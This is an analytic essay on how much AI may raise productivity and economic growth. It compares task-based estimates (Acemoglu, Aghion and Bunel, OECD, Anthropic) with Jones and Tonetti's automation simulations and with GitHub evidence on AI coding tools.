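New products and methods do not necessarily make tasks better substitutes. When tasks are complements, adding another essential task can reduce output because it adds another potential bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti therefore assume that people invent new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, such inventions raise productivity at a task without changing σ. They also tried a version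 in which people can invent new goods with new tasks, and many of the predictions stayed the same.

This approach leaves out inventions that make an old task unnecessary. A vaccine, for example, can save a hospital the work of treating a disease, which better nursing would not do. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study a less dramatic change, in which AI carries out several consecutive steps without a person working between them. A firm may then let AI do a step at which people have the advantage, to avoid interrupting the chain. As AI improves, productivity can jump when separate chains become one. A σ estimated before the jump would not capture this gain.

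AI may also replace different kinds of work than earlier machines did. Liu et al. (2025) applied a model based on Hampole and colleagues' work to two centuries of technology. They expect AI to shift demand towards lower-paid and less-educated occupations, in sharp contrast to earlier technologies. Elasticities estimated from the era of factory machinery may therefore be a poor guide to how easily firms can do without cognitive work.

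If AI improves quickly, firms will at first have to use existing methods, and a low short-run σ will limit output. New methods could later raise that limit, so a high long-run elasticity would shorten the delay that the bottleneck argument predicts but not remove it.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that the slow growth Jones finds comes almost entirely from the assumed elasticity, and that the elasticity stops mattering once general-purpose robots do the tasks now left to people. That is true for human bottlenecks, but the elasticity still matters for automated tasks that improve slowly, such as generating electricity.

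As long as people do some of the tasks, Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are very sensitive to σ. They approximate Φ, the strength of the feedback from new ideas to further ideas, as

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − σ))/*g*.

Here *h* is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the growth rate of output. For US private business they use 0.5, 1.7 and 3 percent. If these numbers stay the same, Φ changes with σ as follows:

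| σ | Φ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 |

Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1 and no essential task stays human forever. With these rounded figures, Φ reaches 1 when σ is about 0.32, almost exactly the value Jones and Tonetti chose. Long-run growth would settle at about 4 percent a year if σ were 0.1 but would explode if σ were 0.5, although that could still take many decades. No existing estimate of σ is precise enough to distinguish between these cases.

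## Estimates from the share of tasks that AI affects

Most forecasts for the next ten years leave out σ, which has little effect as long as productivity gains are small. They need only the size of each activity and how much it improves. Estimates made this way of AI's contribution to US TFP growth range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point a year. They use mostly the same arithmetic but different inputs.

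### Hulten's theorem

Charles Hulten proved the underlying result in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by

(the activity's sales / GDP) × (the activity's productivity gain),

and the gains from different activities add up.

Suppose a country produces only bread. A mill sells $40 million of flour to a bakery, which sells $100 million of bread. GDP is $100 million, because the price of the bread includes the cost of the flour. If the mill becomes 1 percent more productive, it can make the same amount of flour with $400,000 less labour and capital, which is 0.4 percent of GDP. If the bakery becomes 1 percent more productive, it makes $1 million more bread from the same inputs, or 1 percent of GDP. Together the two improvements add 1.4 percent to GDP. When tasks do not supply one another, each task's weight is its cost share, and the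 weights add up to 1.

The formula leaves out how people respond to the change. Some millers might become bakers, for example. In an efficient economy this hardly matters at first, because an extra worker adds the same value everywhere. But if the bakery were a monopoly that kept output low to keep its prices high, an extra baker would add more value than an extra miller, and the formula would leave out the gain from moving people.

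### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI, counting only the savings on work that people already do. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split his calculation into four factors:

1. Tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP are exposed to AI. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who called a task exposed if language models could significantly reduce the time it takes.
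2. Firms will find AI profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision that weighed the costs of adopting a system against the benefits.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of the affected tasks by 27 percent, the average of 14 percent for customer service agents and 40 percent for professionals' writing tasks.
4. Labour accounts for 57 percent of the value of exposed work.

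The result is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.7 percent over the decade, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. It is small mainly because AI affects only 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks, which is the product of the first two factors.

Acemoglu's first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated a ten-year total of 0.71 percent, which he has since lowered to 0.66 percent. He considers even that too high, because the experiments behind the 27 percent figure covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and later gains will have to come from harder ones. Adjusting for this lowered the draft's estimate to 0.55 percent. The blog post warns readers not to mistake the ten-year total for an annual rate, and its author would find 0.71 percentage points a year plausible.

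### Larger estimates from other inputs

Aghion and Bunel get almost exactly that from the same formula. They object that the 23 percent is based on the assumption that AI will not become cheaper to use for ten years. The computer vision study also projected that the profitable share would reach about 50 percent within a decade if costs fell by 22 percent a year, as the cost of computing has recently, and about 80 percent if they halved every year.

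Aghion and Bunel put exposure at 60 percent, based on a study that rated the abilities each job requires rather than the job's tasks. They raise the cost saving to 40 percent by including an experiment with programmers, and they keep Acemoglu's labour share of 57 percent. They estimate that TFP rises by 6.8 percent over the decade, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The lowest and highest values they consider for each factor give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

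Both calculations apply the average saving to every task that is profitable to automate, which is probably too generous. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch a task from workers to machines exactly when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. Tasks that become worth automating only near the end of the decade would therefore add less than the formula implies.

OECD economists replaced the profitable share with a forecast of how many firms will adopt AI. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) bases its adoption forecasts on how earlier technologies spread. About 30 percent of US firms would use AI in core business functions by 2034 if it spreads as electricity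 did, and about 60 percent if it spreads as mobile phones did.

They assume a 30 percent gain on exposed tasks and do not multiply it by labour's share, because an employee who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. Leaving out Acemoglu's labour share of 57 percent makes the result 1.75 times as large. For the United States and the United Kingdom, they project an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. Labour productivity rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more capital. If labour receives two thirds of income, the range is equivalent to about 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth. Japan and Italy gain only 0.2 to 0.8 points of labour productivity growth, partly because finance and other knowledge-intensive services make up less of their economies.

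In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its AI system, Claude, read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI saved about 80 percent of the time. Claude also estimated how each occupation divides its working time among tasks. Anthropic weighted the savings by these time shares and by each occupation's share of US wages, and assumed that AI saved no time on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

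If every US employer adopted such systems over ten years and the systems did not improve, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP growth by about 1.1. Software developers would contribute 19 percent of the labour productivity gain. Anthropic stresses that this is not a prediction, since it expects AI to keep improving.

| Estimate | Share of work exposed | Adoption within ten years | Saving on an affected task | Extra TFP growth per year |
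|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues (US, 2025) | 10–80%, depending on the sector | 30–60% of firms | 30%, for labour and capital alike | about 0.3–0.9 points |
| Anthropic | about 11% of wages (implied) | 100% | 80% of working time | about 1.1 points |

Aghion and Bunel's result is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Their exposure figure is three times his, their adoption figure is 2.2 times his, and their saving is 1.5 times his. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for about half of the gap and adoption for about a third.

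Anthropic's estimate is high for a different reason. A task that takes 80 percent less time is done five times as fast, and Anthropic counts this gain as the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61. If all the tasks in the conversations had this typical gain, they would need to make up only 11 percent of wages to produce a total gain of 18 percent over the decade. The estimate therefore depends mostly on very large time savings in a small part of the economy, together with universal adoption.

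### How good the inputs are

Anthropic's data probably overstate the time that Claude saves, because they leave out the time people spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends. Anthropic notes that controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings, such as 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and that some found none. Anthropic also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Although Claude had only each task's title and description, its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Claude overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated that of long ones.

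That test covered how long individual tasks take, not the share of the working week they take up. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of these shares only for consistency. They built their own estimates from surveys of how often people perform each task and from language models' rankings of which tasks take longer. Time shares matter because the tasks exposed to AI may take up little of a worker's time. By one common measure, 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, but these are mostly things like keeping records and planning treatments, which take 16 percent of their time.

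Weighting tasks by time lowers measured exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones. It also replaces 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of the list. The effect on an economy-wide estimate therefore depends on how many people work in each group and what they earn.

Actual use is also far from universal. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers and found that AI was used in many occupations and tasks, but by fewer than half of the workers in most of them. Exposure scores explained only part of the variation in use. They also found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. Almost anyone could ask for help with an email, so such a request doesn't show whose productivity has gone up.

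### Revisions since 2024

The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) raised their estimate in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, which models 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The average task-level gain across the seven studies in their *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* is 37 percent, compared with the 30 percent used in the 2025 calculation.

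According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a post on an AI vendor's blog, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the gain in labour productivity from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year after allowing for tasks that Claude does not complete reliably. At the labour share that Anthropic used, this is about 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

Anthropic's adjusted figure is thus close to Aghion and Bunel's and within the OECD range, while Acemoglu's remains far lower. The agreement among the other three is limited evidence that they are right, because none of them measured a typical hour of work in a typical job. Aghion and Bunel and the OECD economists take their task-level savings from a small set of experiments in customer service, writing and programming, and Anthropic's data come from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude.

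### Where the theorem fails

Hulten's formula is exact for tiny changes. For large changes, it is exact only if the activity's share of spending stays constant as its productivity rises, which happens when σ is 1. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi added a second-order term that accounts for changes in the share. When tasks are complements, the share falls as an activity improves and rises as it gets worse, so each further improvement adds less and each further loss does more damage.

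The CES function shows how large the error can be, for example when an activity has a cost share of 10 percent, σ is 0.5 and all other inputs are held fixed.

| Productivity of the activity | Output with a constant 10% share | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the original | −21% | −47% |
| Half | −6.7% | −9.1% |
| 1 percent higher | +0.10% | +0.10% |
| Double | +7.2% | +5.3% |
| Ten times | +26% | +9.9% |

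For moderate changes, the second-order correction amounts to using the average of the share before and after the change. When productivity doubles, the share falls from 10 to 5.3 percent, and the average gives a gain of 5.4 percent, very close to the true 5.3 percent. When productivity rises tenfold, the average gives about 14 percent, which is closer than the 26 percent estimated from the initial share but still too high. The losses explain why cost shares are a poor guide to what an economy can do without. Electricity is a small expense for most offices, but a long power cut stops nearly all their work.

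Accounting for bottlenecks barely changes Acemoglu's estimate, because he assumes moderate savings on very few tasks. Even if σ were 0.3 and nobody changed tasks, his ten-year gain would fall by only about 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic's figure falls much more. If AI makes 11 percent of work five times as fast and the share of that work stays constant, output per hour rises by about 20 percent over the decade. At a σ of 0.3, it rises by 12 percent if people can spend the time they save on any of the remaining tasks, and by 5 percent if they cannot. The annual gain therefore falls from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.1 or 0.5, before any allowance for unreliable work.

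Anthropic recognises the problem and lists tasks that might become bottlenecks. A home inspector can write reports faster with AI but still has to drive to the house. AI helps teachers plan lessons but not enforce rules in the classroom. The estimate of 1.8 points does not account for these possible bottlenecks.

The OECD model includes bottlenecks at the level of sectors. Filippucci and colleagues add the direct gain in each sector to the benefit for other sectors that buy its products (as the bakery benefits from cheaper flour), then subtract a loss from the Baumol effect. In their pessimistic scenarios, demand barely responds to prices, and workers and capital cannot change sectors. In *奇跡か伝説か?*, the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) points out that Japan loses the most of all the countries in the projections once the model includes such frictions and uneven gains. The loss would be smaller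 if robots spread the improvements to manual work.

The loss from uneven growth should be small with gains as modest as those in the 2025 projections. A 30 percent task gain and 60 percent adoption make a sector with 80 percent of its tasks exposed about 14 percent more productive over ten years, and one with 30 percent exposed about 5 percent more productive. If the more exposed sectors make up a quarter of the economy and σ is 0.3, uneven growth lowers the total productivity gain by less than 0.2 percentage points over the decade. Gains are more uneven within a sector, because some tasks become much faster and others don't change, so a model of sectors leaves out some of the bottlenecks.

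### New products and faster research

The formula counts AI's benefits only as a cheaper way to do existing work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main complaint, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. For instance, the first treatment for a previously untreatable disease may be worth a great deal even if it saves nobody any work.

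New tasks can also add bottlenecks. New products are harder to dismiss, but we can roughly judge the size of their effect from earlier technologies. Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate from these earlier cases, without using exposure data. Annual labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points when factories switched to electricity in the 1920s. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s.

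Those increases include the effects of any new products and ways of working that the technologies brought. Yet they are about as large as Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate, which is roughly 1 point when converted to labour productivity. If AI resembles electricity or computers, leaving those effects out of the estimate does not change it much. The comparison is of little use if AI differs from both, and the most obvious difference would be its ability to do research.

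When AI makes production cheaper, output grows faster while firms adopt it, and then growth returns to its old rate. If AI also speeds up research, growth could stay higher for as long as research stays faster. Aghion and Bunel leave the effect on research out of their figures and say that their estimate of 0.68 points may therefore be a lower bound. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. But they add that even if AI identifies several million promising materials, researchers still have to test them in experiments, and that nobody knows how long the benefits will take to arrive. Drug development takes so long that most of the benefits in medicine would fall outside a ten-year forecast.

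A conference abstract from the American Economic Association classifies generative AI as both a technology with many uses, like the electric dynamo, and an invention that speeds up other inventions, like the microscope. It also notes that current growth already includes the contribution of earlier information technology, including machine learning, so AI raises growth only if it contributes more than those technologies did. This caveat applies to every estimate here.

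### Old exposure data

The scores by Eloundou and colleagues describe what language models could do in 2023, and most of the experiments used systems from about the same time. Acemoglu's 20 percent is the number most likely to be out of date. The OECD economists partly address this problem with a second set of scores, which assumes additional software built on the 2023 models. These scores raise exposure in the most affected sectors from about 50 to about 80 percent. Anthropic's data are newer, but they come from a chat service and exclude work people do with AI elsewhere.

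Better systems do not necessarily produce larger savings in practice. Anthropic itself cites a randomised trial in which AI saved developers no time when they built complete software features, even though it speeds up many individual programming tasks. Bick and colleagues' survey suggests that slow adoption could also limit the gains for years, since many workers do not yet use AI for tasks that their coworkers already do with it.

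Updating the exposure scores can raise these estimates by only a limited amount. If AI could help with every task in the economy and every firm used it, then with Aghion and Bunel's saving of 40 percent and labour share of 57 percent, TFP growth would be 2.3 percentage points a year higher for ten years. That would be nearly three times the US average since 1950, but far below explosive growth. Forecasting much faster growth requires assuming much larger savings on each task, and Hulten's formula no longer works for savings that large unless σ is close to 1.

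## What past automation implies for the speed of future growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1880, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could be the next one to hold it at 2 percent. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. He and Christopher Tonetti have measured how much automation contributed to past growth and simulated the same process into the future. Their paper is still a draft (version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026), marked with a warning that "the numbers may change".

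### Growth from machines that keep improving

Jones and Tonetti use official US data on private business and on agriculture since 1950, and on computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They divide TFP growth among better machines, better workers and everything else, such as higher product quality.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine costs the same as a worker at the moment of the switch, so the gain from automation comes afterwards. Suppose a clerk and a machine can process an invoice equally cheaply in 1990, and the machine then improves 3.6 percent a year faster than the clerk. By 2010 the machine costs half as much per invoice. Jones and Tonetti compare this to the founding of Google, which explains very little of economic growth in the company's first year but much more if one counts its later expansion.

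They express TFP growth as

growth from people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead,

where machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year. Official statistics give TFP growth (1.2 percent a year in private business) and capital's share (35 percent), but not the other two terms.

To find them, Jones and Tonetti use the fact that automation concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks, which raises labour productivity even if nobody gets better at anything. Their measure of labour productivity in private business rose by 2.3 percent a year, while machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks annually. With σ at 0.3, people and other sources therefore contributed at most

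2.3 − 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = −0.1 percent a year.

Almost all TFP growth must then have come from machines' lead, which was at least 3.6 points in private business and at least 3 points in every industry studied.

These limits hold only if the tasks that firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people do badly take many hours of labour and are often easy for machines.

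If capital and labour are treated as two simple inputs, the data imply that capital's productivity in private business fell by 1.0 percent a year, although tractors and computers clearly improved. This finding does not require any estimate of how many tasks machines do. A task model can explain the decline, because as machines take over more tasks, less capital is left for each. Alwyn Young reported a similar decline in 2025.

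Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The output of those tasks would have become abundant, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would soon have added almost nothing to output. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. In agriculture, the loss would have been 28 percent. For four other industries, the calculation stops new automation in 1987 instead, and the loss ranges from 20 percent for computers to 57 percent for motor vehicles. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines would have improved just as fast, although researchers might have changed what they worked on if they could not automate new tasks.

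### A share of automated tasks from ChatGPT

The automation rate of 1.7 percent comes from estimates by ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list, for each industry, 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated what percentage of each task was automated in different years. The average for private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

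The method is still rough. The printed instructions for the motor industry have ChatGPT consider the fraction of "farms" that have automated a task, a word presumably left over from the work on agriculture. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

They also recalculated the results for private business with other values of σ and with half of ChatGPT's automation rate:

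| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from people and other sources, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

With half the automation rate, people and other sources could account for almost all TFP growth in private business, and machines need not have improved noticeably faster than people. By the formula above, the growth certain to be lost in a freeze would then be at most about 3 percent of the total. These are minimum values, so machines may still have improved much faster, but the data would no longer show it. The minimum lead of machines over people remains at 2 points or more in computers and retail but becomes negative in software.

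Halving the rate is not an extreme change. Starting from 33 percent in 1950, the automated share would have reached 64 percent in 2023 instead of 81. The assumption about labour costs is just as important, because halving the rate would have the same effect on the estimates as assuming that newly automated tasks used half as much labour as the average human task.

In the column for σ = 0.5, a loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen since 1950 without further automation, because people and other sources would have lowered it by at least 0.9 percent a year. Workers probably didn't get worse at their tasks that quickly. Unless something else reduced productivity, such as a worse allocation of resources, either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

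Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu got a very different result in 2024. They inferred the share of automated tasks from industry data and found that machine productivity at manufacturing tasks had grown little since 1960. Their method assumes that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth, so the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable. Still, the disagreement suggests that machines' lead is far from certain.

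### Computing power and the income it earns

Computers provide evidence about bottlenecks that does not depend on ChatGPT. Jones points out that he now carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as in the early 1970s. Yet income per person, growing at 2 percent a year, has not quite tripled since then. He explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

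Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti argue that this pattern is expected if σ is below 1.

The decline in the share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent is weak evidence of how far σ is below 1, because computers may also have taken over new tasks. Suppose the price of computing has fallen by 90 percent since 2000. If computers still did the same tasks as then, a σ of 0.84 would explain the decline. With a σ of 0.3, the share for those tasks would have fallen to 0.9 percent. Computers would then have to do about three and a half times as many tasks as in 2000 for the share to be 3.0 percent, assuming all tasks are equally important.

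AI's share of income need not fall in the same way, because it rises as AI takes over more tasks. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold cut in AI's price reduces spending on the tasks AI already does to about a fifth, relative to spending on everything else. AI's total share would still rise if the number of tasks it does grew more than fivefold over the same period. Firms that use Ramp are devoting a rising share of their spending to AI, which suggests that AI may now be at the stage computers reached in the 1990s.

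If machines eventually did every task, capital's share of income would reach 100 percent, no matter how cheap each machine became. The history of computers is therefore a good guide to AI only if people continue to do many essential tasks, as they have with computers.

### Two simulations of future growth

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, part of each year's output funds research, which improves machines and automates more tasks. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate.

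The first simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern. A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 percent better at their tasks and machines about 4 percent better, which matches machines' estimated lead in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent in 2020 to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

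If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero, growth in this simulation eventually settles at 19 percent a year. The feedback strength Φ is 0.95, so close to the threshold of 1 that the transition is extremely slow. If machines can take over every task, income becomes infinite after about two centuries, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that the two economists gave in February. (Infinite income is not a literal forecast. It means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.)

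These results also depend on ChatGPT's automation rate. Halving that rate in the approximate formula for Φ, with everything else unchanged, lowers Φ from 1 to about 0.6. Growth would then settle at about 1.3 percent a year, less than it is now.

In the second simulation, AI makes all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

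Jones and Tonetti describe this as the whole economy growing like the computer industry, but the industry grew faster. Its TFP rose by 12.8 percent a year, of which up to 9 points came from people and other sources, including better products. The simulation uses only the difference between how fast machines and people improved in the industry, with people improving by 0.5 percent a year.

The second simulation starts in 2020, and the US economy has not followed it since. Its dates are more useful as a count from whenever such a break begins, with growth above 6 percent after ten years and infinite income within 40. If the break came in 2027, income would become infinite before 2067. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for the number of years until income becomes infinite,

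1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

Setting Φ to 2.06 and growth to 4.2 percent gives about 23 years. The full simulation gives a longer time because firms still have to automate the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat their two simulations as extremes and expect the real transition to combine elements of both.

Harm could arrive quickly even when benefits arrive slowly. Jones warns that someone could misuse an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system, and damage to a single essential task can be very costly.

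### Changes between versions of the paper

The numbers have changed several times. The January draft, still online in February, estimated a larger lead for machines and predicted a somewhat faster acceleration than the March version. Jones presented new simulations in May.

| Result | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead | at least 5 points | at least 3 points | not given |
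| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | essentially all | at least 87% | not given |
| Extra income by 2060 if history continues | 19% | 13% | about 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | not given | 9.6% | 13% |

The estimates of extra income in 2060, 13 and 19 percent, differ by only about 0.13 percentage points of growth a year over 40 years. The faster simulation has changed more. Bayesian Investor reports that a later version of the paper lowers σ from 0.3 to 0.2 and that growth still reaches 13 percent by 2040. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs as well.

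Estimates of automation's past contribution also depend on what is measured. Balsinde attributes about half of economic growth to automation. According to the January draft, essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950.

### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

On 11 March, Coey published several objections to the January draft. The draft's model assumes that a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, whether or not that task is holding back output. Coey instead expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, because whoever removes one stands to earn a great deal.

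Companies had this incentive in the past too, so the historical automation rate already includes some targeted research. But the Baumol effect could strengthen the incentive. How much this matters depends on whether research can remove the bottleneck. More money might produce a robot that rewires old buildings, but it would not shorten the year-long rentosertib trial.

Coey also argues that AI may change research itself by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments. This could slow the rate at which ideas become harder to find. Suppose that keeping a doubled stock of ideas growing at the same rate took four times as much research instead of eight. In the slow simulation, Φ would then rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for explosive growth. But with growth starting at 2 percent, the rough formula still puts infinite income about 120 years away. Better research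 would bring the explosion forward to the next few decades only if it also sped up automation much sooner.

Another suggestion is to add digital workers to the model. These are AI systems that companies can produce through a separate kind of investment. Jones and Tonetti already let capital fully replace people at any task machines can do, so digital workers would matter most if they could do tasks that existing machines cannot. They could also multiply faster than ordinary capital. Neither advantage would directly help with physical tasks that still need people.

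The model also leaves out machines that help people do a task without replacing them. A nurse with a good monitoring system may look after more patients, even if no machine can do the nurse's job. If AI helped in this way with tasks that always need people, long-run growth could stay above 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Coey adds that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI faster than other technologies.

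Coey complains that the data are outdated, since the past 40 years or more may be a poor guide to the effects of AI progress over the past three to five. The March draft, published 18 days later, partly addresses this by adding the simulation based on computers. It still assumes that ideas become harder to find at the historical rate. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building models that include them.

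### General-purpose AI and robots

Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the slow rate of automation. The blog argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. The blog cites a chart by the research organisation METR showing AI completing longer and longer tasks, and expects similar progress in physical work.

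He predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical labour around 2030. He thinks that by then AI will also outperform people at whichever of Jones's examples of hard-to-automate work matter for growth, such as rewiring buildings. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, limited by things like energy rather than human labour. He believes the model would produce similar growth under his assumptions.

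If machines did 81 percent of tasks in 2023, they would have to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year to reach 99 percent by 2030. That is about 20 times the historical rate in private business and eight times the rate in the computer industry. With σ at 0.2 or 0.3, automation this fast could raise output by more than 50 percent a year if there were enough machines.

Even if software for every physical task existed in 2030, companies would still have to build the robots, and there probably would not be enough of them at first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, investment adds about 8 percent a year to the capital stock before wear and tear, so a shortage of robots could limit growth for some years. But investors might spend much more than 20 percent of output on such a profitable technology.

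Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how long automation can take. More than 20 years have passed since driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and people still do most driving. But much of the work on self-driving cars happened before the threshold that Bayesian Investor describes. If robots learn new tasks much faster than those cars learned to drive, the example will be a poor guide.

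### Growth forecasts for 2030 to 2050

The two simulations diverge sharply within a few years. The table also includes the ten-year estimates based on task shares, converted to labour productivity growth and added to a 2 percent trend.

| Forecast | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from task shares | about 2.1–3.8% | – | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, history continues | 2–2.5% | 2–2.5% | 2–2.5% |
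| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | just over 6% | nearly 10% | over 10% |
| Bayesian Investor | – | at least 30% | – |

The low forecasts allow for continued improvement in AI. Jones expects its capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Bayesian Investor cites forecasts on the prediction market Manifold that are somewhat closer to his own view. Manifold's prices reflect the views of people who choose to trade there, who may be unusually optimistic about AI.

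Growth near 2 percent in 2030 would be consistent with the slow simulation, but also with a faster transition that starts later. Growth of 4 percent or more for several years, and not during a recovery from a recession, would be strong evidence against the slow simulation.

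## What happens to final output when one step gets faster

National growth figures will take years to show which of these forecasts is right. Software development offers an earlier test because developers were among the first to adopt AI widely, and their tools record each stage of the work, from the first line of code to the finished program.

### From lines of code to finished programs

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. Developers save each set of related changes as a "commit". They then open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check the changes before they are added to the project's "repository". A "release" is a packaged version of the program that other people can use.

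The researchers combined these public records with usage data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to identify when each developer started using AI. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit whole files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on an assigned task and submit a pull request. Many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They compared how much each person's activity had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

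| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

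The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, some from 2022 and some from 2025. It also slightly overstates the gap between commits and releases, because it includes the effect of autonomous agents on commits but not on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent and releases by 30 percent.

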